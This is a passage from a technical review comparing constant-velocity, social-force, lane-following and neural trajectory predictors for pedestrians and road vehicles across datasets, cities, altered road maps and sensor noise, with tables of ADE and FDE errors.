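In the mall, Trajectron++ becomes less accurate relative to the other predictors as the forecast horizon grows. In the room with three obstacles, it is the most accurate of the three predictors at 1.6 seconds, but the social force model is more accurate by 4.8 seconds. At 8 seconds, the average error in final position is 2.95 metres for the social force model, 3.79 for Trajectron++ and 4.10 for the constant velocity forecast. Someone walking at 1.3 metres per second covers 10.4 metres in that time, and few people can walk that far in a straight line in a room with obstacles.

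The social force model's poor result at 1.6 seconds may come from how it was tuned. The optimiser minimised the final error at 4.8 seconds, which favours forces that bend the path in the right direction by then, even if they bend it too early. A robot that plans only a second or two ahead would need different settings.

The team fitted the force models to the first 30% of each test dataset but gave the networks no local data. Local fitting made little difference to predictions 4.8 seconds ahead. In the room with three obstacles, the social force model had an ADE of 0.82 metres with locally fitted parameters and 0.80 metres with parameters from ETH. The team doesn't report this comparison for 8 seconds, so part of the force models' lead there could come from local fitting.

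### Rules written by a language model

In the years after these comparisons, networks became much more accurate on ETH and UCY. MoFlow's best-of-20 ADE is 0.20 metres, against 0.32 for Social GAN in Schöller and colleagues' test. Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *TRAJEVO*, asked whether better rules could keep up. Instead of writing the rules themselves, they used a large language model:

1. The program gives the model the code of the constant velocity model, and the model writes a set of variations that each make 20 forecasts.
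2. The program runs every variation on four of the ETH and UCY scenes and measures its squared error.
3. The model combines the code of more and less accurate variations, and rewrites some of the best ones from any earlier round. It also receives a count of how often each of the 20 forecasts was the closest.
4. The program scores the new code and repeats the process.

A run takes about five minutes and costs about five cents. It produces an ordinary Python function that runs without the language model. The function makes a prediction in 0.65 milliseconds on one processor core, while the networks the team timed took 248 to 375 milliseconds without a graphics card. The function doesn't fully belong to either family of predictors. An engineer can read and edit it like a handcrafted predictor, but no person wrote it, and the search selected its constants for low error on recorded data.

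On the ETH and UCY scenes left out of the search, the evolved rules have an average ADE of 0.35 metres and an average FDE of 0.70 metres. MoFlow is much more accurate, with averages of 0.20 and 0.32 metres. But the evolved rules are more accurate than MoFlow on the Stanford Drone Dataset, which neither the networks nor the search had used. The scores below are for the versions that had used every ETH and UCY scene except Zara2. They are in pixels of the drone image and are for the best of 20 forecasts, except for the constant velocity model, which makes only one.

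| Predictor | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|
| Social force | 33.64 | 60.63 |
| Constant velocity | 18.82 | 37.95 |
| Constant velocity, fan | 16.28 | 31.84 |
| Trajectron++ | 46.78 | 68.59 |
| MoFlow | 17.27 | 27.56 |
| EigenTrajectory | 14.53 | 24.94 |
| TrajEvo's evolved rules | 12.22 | 23.57 |

Zhao and colleagues claim an improvement of over 20% against both handcrafted and learned predictors. The claim holds for ADE against MoFlow and the fan, but not against EigenTrajectory, a network that builds paths from a small number of typical movements. Averaged over all five versions, the evolved rules' ADE is 13% lower than EigenTrajectory's and their FDE is 7% lower.

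The evolved code for Zara1 suggests why the rules do well. Fourteen of its 20 forecasts follow an average of the person's recent velocities, with small random changes. Three turn further to one side, and one slows down slightly. Comments in the code label the remaining two as collision avoidance, but a neighbour's push moves the predicted position by less than 1 cm over the whole forecast. These two forecasts mainly reduce the speed by 10% at every step. Someone walking at 1.3 metres per second ends up 3.4 metres ahead instead of 6.24, so the set covers people who slow down, which the fan does not. The misleading comments also show that someone still needs to check what readable code does.

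### Did weak tuning decide the result?

The other handcrafted predictors in that comparison look weaker than they should. On ETH and UCY, Zhao and colleagues report an ADE of 1.06 metres for the social force model and 0.52 for the constant velocity model. The social force model gives the same forecast as the constant velocity model when the goal is straight ahead, the desired speed is the current speed and the repulsion is zero. A well-fitted version should therefore rarely do much worse, and in the Atlas benchmark it never did at 4.8 seconds. An error twice as large suggests that the parameters or goals were poorly chosen.

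On Zara2, the plain constant velocity model has an ADE of 0.31 metres in Schöller and colleagues' 2019 test and 0.33 in the later one, so the two versions of the data must be similar. Making a fan of 20 forecasts reduced the error to 0.21 metres in the first test but only to 0.28 in the second. The evolved rules scored 0.27 on the same scene, which is worse than the fan's 0.21 in the first test.

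If a well-tuned fan improved on the constant velocity model by the same proportion at Stanford as it did on ETH and UCY in 2019, its ADE would be about 13.5 pixels and its FDE about 25.6. This estimate is rough because the best width for the fan may differ between sites. With those errors, the fan, which has one parameter, would be about as accurate as EigenTrajectory, and the evolved rules' lead over it would fall from 25% to about 10%.

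Data preparation may also have hurt some of the networks. Trajectron++ has two and a half times the error of the constant velocity model at Stanford, although it does reasonably well there when trained on local data. A mismatch in scale could explain this, because a network trained on positions in metres would receive much larger numbers if the Stanford positions were in pixels. The evolved code also has constants in metres, including a distance of 1.05 metres within which neighbours affect its predictions. Zhao and colleagues don't explain how they converted the Stanford tracks, so readers can't tell which predictors the conversion favoured.

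### A newer network on the same move

Lee, Bae and Jeon (2026), in *Revisiting Numerical Forecasting Models for Language-Based Trajectory Prediction*, report much lower errors for a move from ETH and UCY to Stanford. They started with LMTraj, a language model that reads and writes positions as text, and refined it with reinforcement learning. The refined version, MoRE, earns a reward for forecasts that are close to the recorded path and to the forecasts of five other networks. If $\hat{S}$ is the forecast and $S$ the recorded path, the reward is

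$$R = -\text{MSE}(\hat{S}, S) + 0.5\,(\mu - 0.05\,\sigma)$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. Each of the five networks gives a score, which is minus the mean squared error between MoRE's forecast and its own. The mean of these scores is $\mu$ and their standard deviation is $\sigma$, so a forecast earns less if it is close to some of the networks and far from others.

Without training on Stanford data, MoRE has an ADE of 9.14 pixels and an FDE of 15.32, compared with 10.03 and 17.93 for LMTraj. If these figures are comparable with those for TrajEvo, MoRE's ADE is 27% lower than the evolved rules' average and its FDE is 36% lower, which would overturn the 2025 result.

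Both teams used the same basic settings. They predicted twelve future positions from eight past ones, scored the best of 20 forecasts, and measured errors in pixels. But neither team describes how it prepared the Stanford tracks, and Lee and colleagues give no constant velocity score for them. That score would show whether the two versions of the data are equally difficult, because if they are, the same simple rule should have nearly the same error on both.

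According to Lee and colleagues, MoFlow has an ADE of 7.5 pixels when trained on Stanford data. In the TrajEvo comparison, where it was trained on ETH and UCY, its ADE is 17.27, more than twice as high. MoRE's error rises much less, from 6.4 pixels with Stanford training to 9.14 without. Either MoRE transfers far better than MoFlow, or TrajEvo's version of the Stanford data is harder. Until someone runs MoRE and the evolved rules on the same tracks, MoRE's results are good evidence that a network can transfer to this dataset, but weak evidence that it does so better than the evolved rules.

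Even on its own figures, MoRE has a 43% higher ADE and a 61% higher FDE in an unfamiliar place than with local training. Lee and colleagues also caution that one transfer experiment doesn't establish robustness to other kinds of shift.

### One forecast instead of twenty

Scoring the best of 20 forecasts greatly affects the comparison. The table shows ADE and FDE in metres on ETH and UCY, always for a scene left out of training. The figures for the four networks come from Lee and colleagues. One of the four, SocialVAE, is an earlier network that generates forecasts from random draws.

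| Predictor | ADE, one forecast | ADE, best of 20 | FDE, one forecast | FDE, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity, Schöller and colleagues | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Constant velocity, Zhao and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.47 | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| SocialVAE | 0.54 | 0.21 | 1.12 | 0.33 |
| EigenTrajectory | 0.51 | 0.21 | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| LMTraj | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| MoRE | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.29 |

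The second row is the better reference for the networks. Both recent papers give the same best-of-20 results for MoFlow and EigenTrajectory on these scenes, which suggests that both papers use the usual version of the data, while the 2019 test included shorter tracks. With one forecast, EigenTrajectory's ADE is only 1 cm lower than the constant velocity model's, and SocialVAE's is slightly higher. With 20 forecasts, both networks have less than half the fan's error. Their advantage is therefore mainly in listing possible paths, and much less in choosing the most likely one.

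A planner that uses a single forecast per person would therefore gain very little from EigenTrajectory in a new scene, despite the large difference in the headline score. A planner that considers several forecasts could gain more, if the probabilities given to those forecasts are accurate there.

MoRE and LMTraj improve on the constant velocity model's single forecast, especially at the end. Their FDE is 27 cm lower, a reduction of nearly a quarter, although their ADE is only about 8% lower. LMTraj alone achieved nearly all of this improvement. Refining it into MoRE reduced the best-of-20 ADE by 9%, but the single-forecast ADE by only a millimetre.

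The same question applies to TrajEvo, whose instructions to the language model give the aim as "at least one good trajectory, not necessarily 20". The search didn't reward making any particular forecast the best guess or attaching useful probabilities, and TrajEvo doesn't report a single-forecast score. Its lead at Stanford is therefore in covering what people might do. A robot that has to act on one forecast could still do better with the first few of the evolved rules, but that would need a separate test.

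### Crowds

In a 2021 review, Korbmacher and Tordeux questioned whether rule-based models were still worth using to predict individual paths over a few seconds, because neural networks had lower displacement errors in published tests. Those tests mostly used sparse scenes, so Korbmacher, Dang and Tordeux added recordings of crowds in *Predicting pedestrian trajectories at different densities* (2023).

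The average density in the ETH and UCY scenes ranges from 0.13 to 0.38 people per square metre. For denser conditions, the team used six laboratory experiments, with 0.38 to 3 people per square metre on average, in which two groups walked towards each other through a corridor 4 metres wide. The predictors were the constant velocity model, the social force model, ORCA, a plain LSTM and Social LSTM. The social force model and ORCA are handcrafted, but an optimiser fitted their parameters to the training data.

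The networks had lower displacement errors than the handcrafted models at every density, but their forecasts contained many more collisions than the handcrafted models' forecasts or the recordings. Crowding makes this worse because people are closer together. By a rough calculation, each person has about 7 square metres at 0.14 people per square metre, so neighbours are typically about 2.7 metres apart. At 3 people per square metre, they are about 58 cm apart. Two forecasts that are each 30 cm off in opposite directions make no practical difference at the lower density, but at the higher density they can put two people in the same spot.

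Some of the predicted collisions may be artefacts of the measure. A test that counts a collision whenever two people come within a fixed distance will also count people who walk closely side by side. Korbmacher and colleagues propose using time to collision instead, which is how long two people would take to touch if both kept their current velocities. This time is short for people approaching each other head-on, but people walking in parallel would never touch, however close they are. Korbmacher and colleagues also suggest including time to collision in the loss when training a network.

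Their accuracy results apply to familiar places. They set aside 15% of the data for testing instead of leaving out whole scenes, so the networks had trained on similar movement. In the corridor, people walk in only two main directions, and a network can learn this from the training portion. The difference in how the data were split may explain why LSTMs beat the constant velocity model here, while a plain LSTM did worse than that model in Schöller and colleagues' test, which used scenes the LSTM hadn't seen. In that test, the LSTM had an average ADE of 0.99 metres, compared with 0.39 for the constant velocity model.

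To test whether density itself makes a predictor less accurate, researchers could train it on the sparse corridor experiments and test it on the dense ones. Only the crowd would change, since the building and sensors are the same. The data already allow a related check, because the university scene and the sparsest corridor experiment both have an average density of 0.38. If a network's error rose between those two, density couldn't be the reason.

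Collisions remain a weakness of newer networks. On ETH and UCY, Lee and colleagues found that 2.1% of MoRE's predictions involve a collision, the lowest rate among the networks they compared. They also found that 22.5% of people in the recordings have someone within 45 cm, compared with 23.4% in MoRE's predictions and between 25.7% and 27.1% in those of the other networks. The networks tend to place people slightly too close together, even in these fairly sparse scenes.

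### What a move does to the ranking

Dividing a network's error by that of the constant velocity model on the same test makes it easier to compare moves with different units and difficulty. For Stanford, the divisor is the fan's error, because the networks there made 20 forecasts.

| Training data | Test data | Network | Network's ADE ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other ETH and UCY scenes | Hotel | RED | 1.74 |
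| Other ETH and UCY scenes | Remaining four scenes, average | RED | 1.02 |
| ETH | Japanese mall | Trajectron++ | 1.10 |
| ETH | Room, one obstacle | Trajectron++ | 0.96 |
| ETH | Room, three obstacles | Trajectron++ | 0.97 |
| ETH and UCY except Zara2 | Stanford | EigenTrajectory | 0.89 |
| ETH and UCY except Zara2 | Stanford | MoFlow | 1.06 |
| ETH and UCY except Zara2 | Stanford | Trajectron++ | 2.87 |

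In six of the eight rows, the network's ADE is within about 11% of the constant velocity model's, above or below. In the other two, the network does much worse, though the Stanford result may come from the conversion to pixels. This pattern favours the constant velocity model for someone choosing a predictor before collecting local data, because a network would probably make ADE slightly better or worse, with some risk of making it much worse. MoRE may improve those odds, but it isn't in the table because it has no constant velocity score at Stanford.

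The ratios don't show when the constant velocity model, their reference, is badly wrong. Where most people walk steadily, the stops and turns it misses barely affect its average error. A network that predicted half the stops at a crossing could be much more useful to a car than its ratio suggests.

The choice of predictor should also depend on how the new site differs. If people there mostly walk straight, as in the mall, the constant velocity model is hard to improve on at any of the horizons tested. If obstacles force them to turn and the machine has to plan 5 to 8 seconds ahead, a social force model fitted somewhere with similar turning is the better choice. Over a second or two, a network may be slightly more accurate at such a site. If the main direction of travel or the coordinate system changes, a network trained without rotated paths can fail, as RED did at the hotel.

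The comparison is least certain when the new place is much more crowded. In the corridor experiments, networks had lower displacement error and handcrafted models predicted fewer collisions, but the networks had trained on that corridor. If a robot moved from an empty campus to a busy station concourse, its network would not have trained there and could still predict too many collisions.

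## How the two kinds compare on road vehicles across datasets and cities

The constant velocity model performs much worse relative to networks on road vehicles than on pedestrians. Cars travel further during a forecast and follow lanes, so a predictor that ignores the map soon goes wrong. A handcrafted rule that follows lanes avoids this problem, but few studies have compared such a rule with networks in unfamiliar places. Most compare networks with each other.

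### Why the map matters more

A car driving at 50 km/h round a bend with a radius of 100 metres covers 83 metres in 6 seconds, and the constant velocity model puts it 34 metres from its true position. A rule that moves the car along the centre of its lane at its present speed has no error here. But if the car brakes at 2 m/s², the rule's forecast ends about 36 metres too far along the lane. At a junction, the rule also requires a guess about which lane the driver will take.

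Cars also have physical limits that pedestrians lack. They can't step sideways, and friction limits their speed in a bend of radius $R$ to

$$v_{max} = \sqrt{\mu g R}$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $g$ is gravity. With $\mu = 0.7$, a car can take a 15-metre bend at no more than about 10 m/s. These limits apply in every city, so a designer can build them into a rule or a network.

Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) tested straight extrapolation on real roads in *UniTraj*. They used a Kalman filter to forecast where vehicles from three datasets would be 6 seconds later. The forecast was within 10 metres of the true position for about 46% of vehicles in Argoverse 2, 42% in nuScenes and 24% in Waymo. The makers of these datasets favoured interesting scenes, so the filter would do better in ordinary driving.

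A network that receives a map doesn't necessarily use it well. *Stay on Track* (2023) points out that a vehicle's past motion is a good guide to its future path on a straight road or in the middle of a corner, but misleads a network when the driver is approaching a turn and has not yet started it.

### From Argoverse 2 to Waymo

Yao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations*, trained three networks on Argoverse 2 and tested them on Waymo. They first brought the two datasets to one format:

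- Every network received 5 seconds of history, as in Argoverse 2. A Waymo scene lasts 9.1 seconds, so the team scored only the next 4.1 seconds, although the networks had trained on 6-second forecasts.
- The maps kept only lane centres and crosswalks, because Waymo has no lane boundaries inside junctions.
- Each scene counted one road user, who had to be visible throughout and could not be the recording car.

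Two of the networks, QCNet and Forecast-MAE, are transformers with about 7.6 million and 1.9 million parameters. They take in tracks and lanes as sequences of points. The team's own network, EP (short for "everything polynomial"), has about 345,000 parameters and represents tracks and lanes as smooth curves. It describes 5 seconds of history with a fifth-degree polynomial:

$$p(s) = \sum_{n=0}^{5} \binom{5}{n}\, s^n (1-s)^{5-n}\, \omega_n \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

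Here $s$ runs from the start of the history to the end, and the six control points $\omega_n$ set the curve's shape. These points replace 50 recorded positions, reducing 100 numbers to 12. The curve can't follow small jumps between positions, so much of the sensor noise disappears. Lanes are represented as third-degree curves.

EP predicts position, velocity and acceleration at 3 and 6 seconds. Together with the current position, these determine the seven coefficients of a sixth-degree curve in each direction. This gives EP an inductive bias towards smooth motion, but the curve can still leave the lane.

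The team trained EP in two main ways. EP-F gives most weight to the road user being scored, as Forecast-MAE does, while EP-Q gives equal weight to all road users in the scene, as QCNet does. The table shows errors in metres after training on Argoverse 2.

| Network | ADE of top forecast, Argoverse 2 | Same, Waymo | Best-of-six FDE, Argoverse 2 | Same, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.90 | 1.32 | 0.70 | 1.02 |
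| Forecast-MAE | 0.99 | 1.74 | 0.79 | 1.54 |
| EP-F | 1.08 | 1.32 | 0.87 | 1.38 |
| EP-Q | 1.16 | 1.14 | 0.92 | 1.15 |

For a planner that uses one forecast, EP-Q is the least accurate network on Argoverse 2 but the most accurate on Waymo. When the networks are scored on the best of six forecasts, EP-Q's error rises less than QCNet's from Argoverse 2 to Waymo, but QCNet is still more accurate on Waymo.

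EP's small size doesn't fully explain its robustness. When Yao and colleagues shrank the other two networks to 413,000 and 313,000 parameters, EP still lost less accuracy between datasets. Training on everyone in the scene also helps, lowering the ADE of QCNet's top forecast on Waymo from 1.63 metres to 1.32.

Adding mirror images of the scenes to the training data reduced the FDE of EP-F's top forecast on Argoverse 2 from 2.56 to 2.50 metres, but raised it on Waymo from 3.45 to 3.53 metres. Mirrored traffic keeps left, whereas traffic in both datasets keeps right, although differences this small could also come from variation between training runs.

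### Why the larger dataset seemed to transfer worse

In *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) found that EP-Q and QCNet transferred worse from Waymo to Argoverse 2 than in the other direction. They had expected the opposite because, after preparation, Waymo has 472,000 training scenes and Argoverse 2 has 200,000. When the networks were trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2, the ADE of EP-Q's top forecast rose by 78%, from 0.82 to 1.46 metres, but it fell by 2% in the other direction. QCNet's best-of-six FDE rose by 74%, compared with 45% in the other direction.

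The team suggests that its own preparation made Waymo too easy. Waymo's makers chose scenes in which something difficult happens after the first 1.1 seconds. With 5 seconds of history, much of the turning and braking is already over when the forecast begins. To check this, the team compared each road user's movement with constant velocity:

$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{(\mathbf{p}_{end} - \mathbf{p}_{start})\,\mathbf{R}_{start}}{|\mathbf{v}_{start}| \times 4.1\ \text{s}}$$

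The matrix $\mathbf{R}_{start}$ separates forward from sideways movement. A car that continues at 10 m/s covers 41 metres and scores (1, 0). If it brakes and covers 20.5 metres, it scores (0.5, 0). Waymo scores are closer to (1, 0) when the forecast begins after 5 seconds than after 1.1 seconds, so the longer history made the task easier. The team does not show this measure for Argoverse 2.

They also suggest that sensor noise matters. Waymo tracks are cleaner than those in Argoverse 2, so a network trained on Waymo is exposed to less of this noise.

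Argoverse 2 may also be harder to predict. One can separate this from poor transfer by comparing two copies of a network on the same test set, one trained on the dataset the test set comes from and one trained on the other dataset. The published best-of-six FDE figures allow this comparison.

| Network | Waymo test, trained on Waymo | Waymo test, trained on Argoverse 2 | Argoverse 2 test, trained on Argoverse 2 | Argoverse 2 test, trained on Waymo |
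|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.70 m | 1.02 m (+46%) | 0.70 m | 1.21 m (+73%) |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.83 m | 1.54 m (+85%) | 0.79 m | 1.37 m (+73%) |
| EP-Q | 0.80 m | 1.15 m (+43%) | 0.92 m | 1.20 m (+30%) |

On this measure, Forecast-MAE and EP-Q transfer better from Waymo than from Argoverse 2. QCNet is the exception, but it ran out of memory on Waymo, so the team limited it to 50 road users and 80 map elements per scene. The surprising result therefore seems to come largely from the difficulty of the test data. The comparison is still imperfect because training used 6-second forecasts on Argoverse 2 and 4.1-second forecasts on Waymo.

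Neither study tested a constant velocity model or a lane-following rule, which would have measured the difficulty directly. Yao's later dissertation, *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026), extends the polynomial approach to forecasts for several road users at once and again reports better transfer between the two datasets.

### Whether more varied data closes the gap

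Feng and colleagues tested transfer among three datasets, forecasting vehicle trajectories 6 seconds ahead from 2 seconds of history. The table shows best-of-six FDE in metres for MTR, a transformer with 60 million parameters.

| Training data | Vehicle tracks | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.33 | 3.89 | 6.72 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.10 | 1.68 | 4.04 |
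| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 2.52 | 3.14 | 1.78 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 1.81 | 1.61 | 1.78 |

Networks trained on Waymo transfer best to other datasets. On nuScenes, the network trained on Waymo has only 8% more error than the one trained on nuScenes itself. Dataset size isn't the only reason, because the ranking stayed the same when the team trained a smaller network, AutoBot, on 30,000 samples from each dataset. Waymo also has about twice the share of turning vehicles. *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also describes Waymo as having more turns and fewer straight scenes than nuScenes and the nuPlan dataset.

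Training MTR on all three datasets together reduced its error on nuScenes by 22%, with the largest improvements on turns. But this training included data from every dataset in the test, so the result doesn't show how well MTR would predict on a fourth. A stronger test would be to train it on two of the datasets and test it on the third.

Varied training data also has to be realistic. After training on 30,000 computer-generated scenes, AutoBot had a best-of-six ADE of 8.36 metres on nuScenes, compared with 1.28 metres after training on nuScenes itself. Training on both gave 1.30 metres, so adding the generated scenes did not improve accuracy.

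To separate the effect of location from other differences between datasets, Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on 10,000 samples from each of three cities in nuPlan, whose recordings share a format. Their score, where lower is better, adds $(1-p)^2$ to the best-of-six FDE, where $p$ is the probability the network assigned to its closest forecast.

| Training city | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
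|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The network trained in Boston does worse in Pittsburgh than in Singapore, so left-hand traffic, the team's explanation for Singapore's poor transfer, can't fully explain the differences between cities. A company can't assume that a predictor will keep its accuracy just because the new city is in the same country. Transfer also depends on direction, since a network loses much less accuracy going from Pittsburgh to Boston than going the other way.

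Some failures are too large for unfamiliar driving habits to explain. *Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones* (2026) reports that a network trained on US motorways had an average error of 7.08 metres after one second on a Chinese expressway. For the constant velocity model to make an error that large in one second, a car would have to speed up or brake at 14 m/s², about twice what its tyres allow on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.7.

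With a good speed measurement, constant velocity would therefore have been more accurate. *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble* also found that a rule can beat a network across datasets. An error that large after one second suggests a mismatch in the data format, such as in the units or coordinates.

### Roads with altered shapes

Changing only the road shows more directly whether a network uses the map. In *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021) took scenes from the first Argoverse dataset and shifted the road sideways, starting 5 metres ahead of the car, to make single bends, double bends and ripples. In one example, the road 27 metres ahead moves 9.2 metres to the side. A car at 9 m/s would get there in about 3 seconds, the length of the forecast. If a bend was too tight for the car's recorded speed, they slowed the car down.

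The team compared three networks with a handcrafted rule that predicts a car will follow the centre of the lane, within the car's steering limits. The table shows the percentage of scenes in which at least one forecast point was off the road.

| Predictor | Original roads | Altered roads |
|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2% | 82% |
| WIMP | 1% | 63% |
| LaneGCN | 1% | 66% |
| Lane-following rule | 0% | 0% |

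For each scene, a program searched for the alteration that put the most forecast points off the road, so the percentages describe the worst case rather than how often the networks would fail on ordinary bends. In a separate test with the gentlest alterations, LaneGCN left the road in only 8% of scenes. The team also searched maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for roads with similar shapes and found real places where LaneGCN failed, though these examples don't show how common such roads are.

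Bahari and colleagues suspect that the networks relied on past motion because it was usually enough to predict the future in the training data. On the altered roads, the bend begins after the recorded history ends, so only the map shows it. Further training on altered scenes reduced LaneGCN's failures from 66% to 46% without reducing its accuracy on the original roads.

The rule's perfect score is weak evidence of its accuracy. The rule follows lane centres and receives the altered map, so it will stay on the road almost by design, but it could still predict the wrong speed or the wrong exit at a junction. The team used it to confirm that a car could physically drive the altered roads and did not report its displacement error.

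Later networks have the same weakness. In *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024), altering the roads in Argoverse 2 raised Wayformer's off-road score from 0.68 to an average of 4.16 across different types and strengths of change. Penalising off-road forecasts during training reduced the score on altered roads to 1.69.

The largest improvement came from using the road's boundaries to guide the forecast. *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested predictors on altered versions of 100 Argoverse 2 scenes. Forecasts from a transformer called HPTR left the road 66% of the time, compared with 1% for a network guided by the boundaries. Like the lane-following rule, that network depends on an accurate map. If roadworks have moved a lane since the last survey, it will keep its forecasts within the old boundaries.

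### From curated tracks to what a car perceives

The tracks a car computes live are noisier than the recordings used in most of these tests, even on familiar streets. Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction Under Sensing and V2X Noise*, added realistic errors to Argoverse 2 and tested five transformers, including QCNet and Forecast-MAE.

For objects the car detects itself, the position error has a standard deviation of 0.1% of the distance, or 5 cm at 50 metres. For objects that are hidden or too far away, the car relies on positions sent by radio from other vehicles or roadside equipment, called vehicle-to-everything communication (V2X). The sender may be wrong about its own location, so the team added further errors with a standard deviation of up to 2 metres. The table shows results for DeMo++, the most robust of the five networks.

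| Noise in the tracks | FDE of top forecast | Best-of-six FDE | Best-of-six ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.70 m | 1.12 m | 0.61 m |
| Sensor noise only | 4.20 m | 1.39 m | 0.86 m |
| With 0.5 m V2X noise | 5.50 m | 1.88 m | 1.33 m |
| With 2 m V2X noise | 9.03 m | 3.40 m | 2.46 m |

Sensor noise with a standard deviation of at most 14 cm raised DeMo++'s best-of-six ADE by 41%, which is as large as some of the increases between datasets. Salehi and colleagues nevertheless describe the networks as relatively robust to such noise.

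The V2X results may be too pessimistic. If the position errors are independent at each time step, a 2-metre standard deviation makes a parked car appear to move at typical speeds of 28 m/s along each axis. Real position errors often change slowly, so they shift the whole track but create much less false movement.

The study does not include a handcrafted predictor. For a car at steady speed, a straight line fitted through all 5 seconds of history would average out much of the independent noise. With 2-metre errors, the line's end point 6 seconds ahead would be off by about 1.7 metres along each axis. That is much less than the 5.3 metres that noise adds to the FDE of DeMo++'s top forecast, although the line would miss every turn.

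The team tried two remedies. Retraining on noisy tracks kept errors within about 1.2 times their values on clean tracks for noise of up to 2 metres. Cleaning the tracks with a Kalman filter worked less well, with errors rising to about 2.5 times the clean-track value for DeMo++ and 4 times for Forecast-MAE. But the filter was always set for position errors of 30 cm, even when they were 2 metres. A filter that matched the actual noise might have worked better.

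### How far the pedestrian findings carry over

Learned predictors lose accuracy in new places for both pedestrians and vehicles, but the loss seems larger for vehicles. Feng and colleagues also trained AutoBot on pedestrians, so the two can be compared using the same network and datasets. The figures show how much higher AutoBot's best-of-six FDE is than that of a copy trained on the test dataset.

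| Move | Vehicles | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo to Argoverse 2 | +42% | +9% |
| Argoverse 2 to Waymo | +118% | +37% |

One likely reason is that vehicle forecasts depend more on roads and maps, which differ from place to place. The failures on altered roads resemble the networks' failure at the hotel, since both followed a change of layout.

The pedestrian results don't justify using constant velocity as the main fallback for cars. A constant-velocity model is still useful for checking the data format and may be adequate for a second or so on a straight road. Over 6 seconds, a lane-following rule is the more sensible handcrafted candidate, provided the map is current. The argument for this rule rests mainly on geometry and its ability to stay on the road, because the main transfer studies did not measure its displacement error. An engineer choosing a predictor for a new city would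 need to score the rule and the network on the same local recordings, with separate results for turns and braking.

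## Making a learned predictor hold up in a new place

A developer whose network predicts well where it was trained but badly in a new city has four options besides abandoning it. The developer can build handcrafted knowledge into the network, as Yao and colleagues did with smooth curves, or add a program that switches between the network and a rule. They can also train the network on more places, or they can use recordings from the new place, the only option that needs local data.

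### A network that corrects the constant velocity model

Huang, Tompkins and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Single Source Domain Generalisation in Trajectory Prediction*, start each forecast from the constant velocity model and train a network to predict only the correction. If $\hat{Y}_{CV}$ is the straight path and $X$ is the recent motion of everyone in the scene, the forecast is

$$\hat{Y} = \hat{Y}_{CV} + \Delta(X, \hat{Y}_{CV})$$

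where $\Delta$ is the network's output. Suppose someone walks at 2 metres per second and nobody in the training data walked faster than 1.5. An ordinary network would have to output larger displacements than it ever did in training. With this design, the rule supplies the 9.6 metres of forward movement and the network only has to predict how the person departs from it.

The team trained on each of the five ETH and UCY scenes in turn and tested on the other four, which gives 20 transfers. The table shows average best-of-20 errors for Social-STGCNN, a network that passes information between pedestrians through a graph.

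| Version | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.89 m | 1.53 m |
| With rotated, mirrored and reversed training paths | 0.83 m | 0.93 m |
| With the constant velocity model | 0.49 m | 0.82 m |
| With the constant velocity model, best of five directions in training | 0.44 m | 0.72 m |
| With the constant velocity model and the extra training paths | 0.40 m | 0.77 m |

In the fourth version, the program draws five straight paths during training, up to 60 degrees to either side, and starts from the one closest to the path the person took. The network is then less likely to learn the bends in paths at the training site as corrections.

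The results don't include the constant velocity model on its own. Its errors don't depend on the training scene, so its average over the 20 transfers is the same as its average over the five scenes. For the fan of 20 forecasts, that average ADE was 0.28 metres in Schöller and colleagues' test and 0.47 in Zhao and colleagues'. The lowest ADE in the table, 0.40 metres, lies between the two. The experiment therefore shows that adding the constant velocity model improves the network, but it's unclear whether the combination is more accurate than the constant velocity model alone.

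A test on artificial paths shows how the correction can do harm. Everyone on these paths moves at a constant velocity, so the rule alone would have no error. At 5 metres per second, a running speed, the network trained on the university scene had an FDE of 14.73 metres without the rule and 3.24 metres with it. The correction caused the entire 3.24-metre error. A developer could limit the size of the correction, but the predictor would then miss some sharp turns.

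Huang and colleagues also moved Trajectron++ from nuScenes, which has two positions per second, to the Lyft driving dataset, which has ten. Adding the rule reduced its single-forecast ADE by 70%, from 85.2 to 25.7, presumably in metres. An average error of 26 metres over six seconds is still useless for driving, so the data would still need to be converted to the right frame rate.

### Equations inside the network

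In *Generating Reliable and Efficient Predictions of Human Motion*, Antonucci, Rosati Papini and colleagues (2020) build the social force model into the structure of a neural network. Small groups of neurons estimate a pedestrian's current velocity, desired speed and goal direction from one second of positions. A fixed part of the network combines these estimates into the social force model's pull towards the goal. The version for open spaces has only 123 parameters. The team trained it on simulated walks, so training needs no real recordings.

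On ETH and UCY, the structured network has an average ADE of 0.45 metres and an FDE of 1.07 metres. The constant velocity model has 0.39 and 0.83, and its ADE is at least as low in every scene. The structured network has a lower ADE than Schöller and colleagues' feed-forward network trained on absolute positions (0.74 metres), but not than the same network trained on displacements and rotated paths (0.42 metres).

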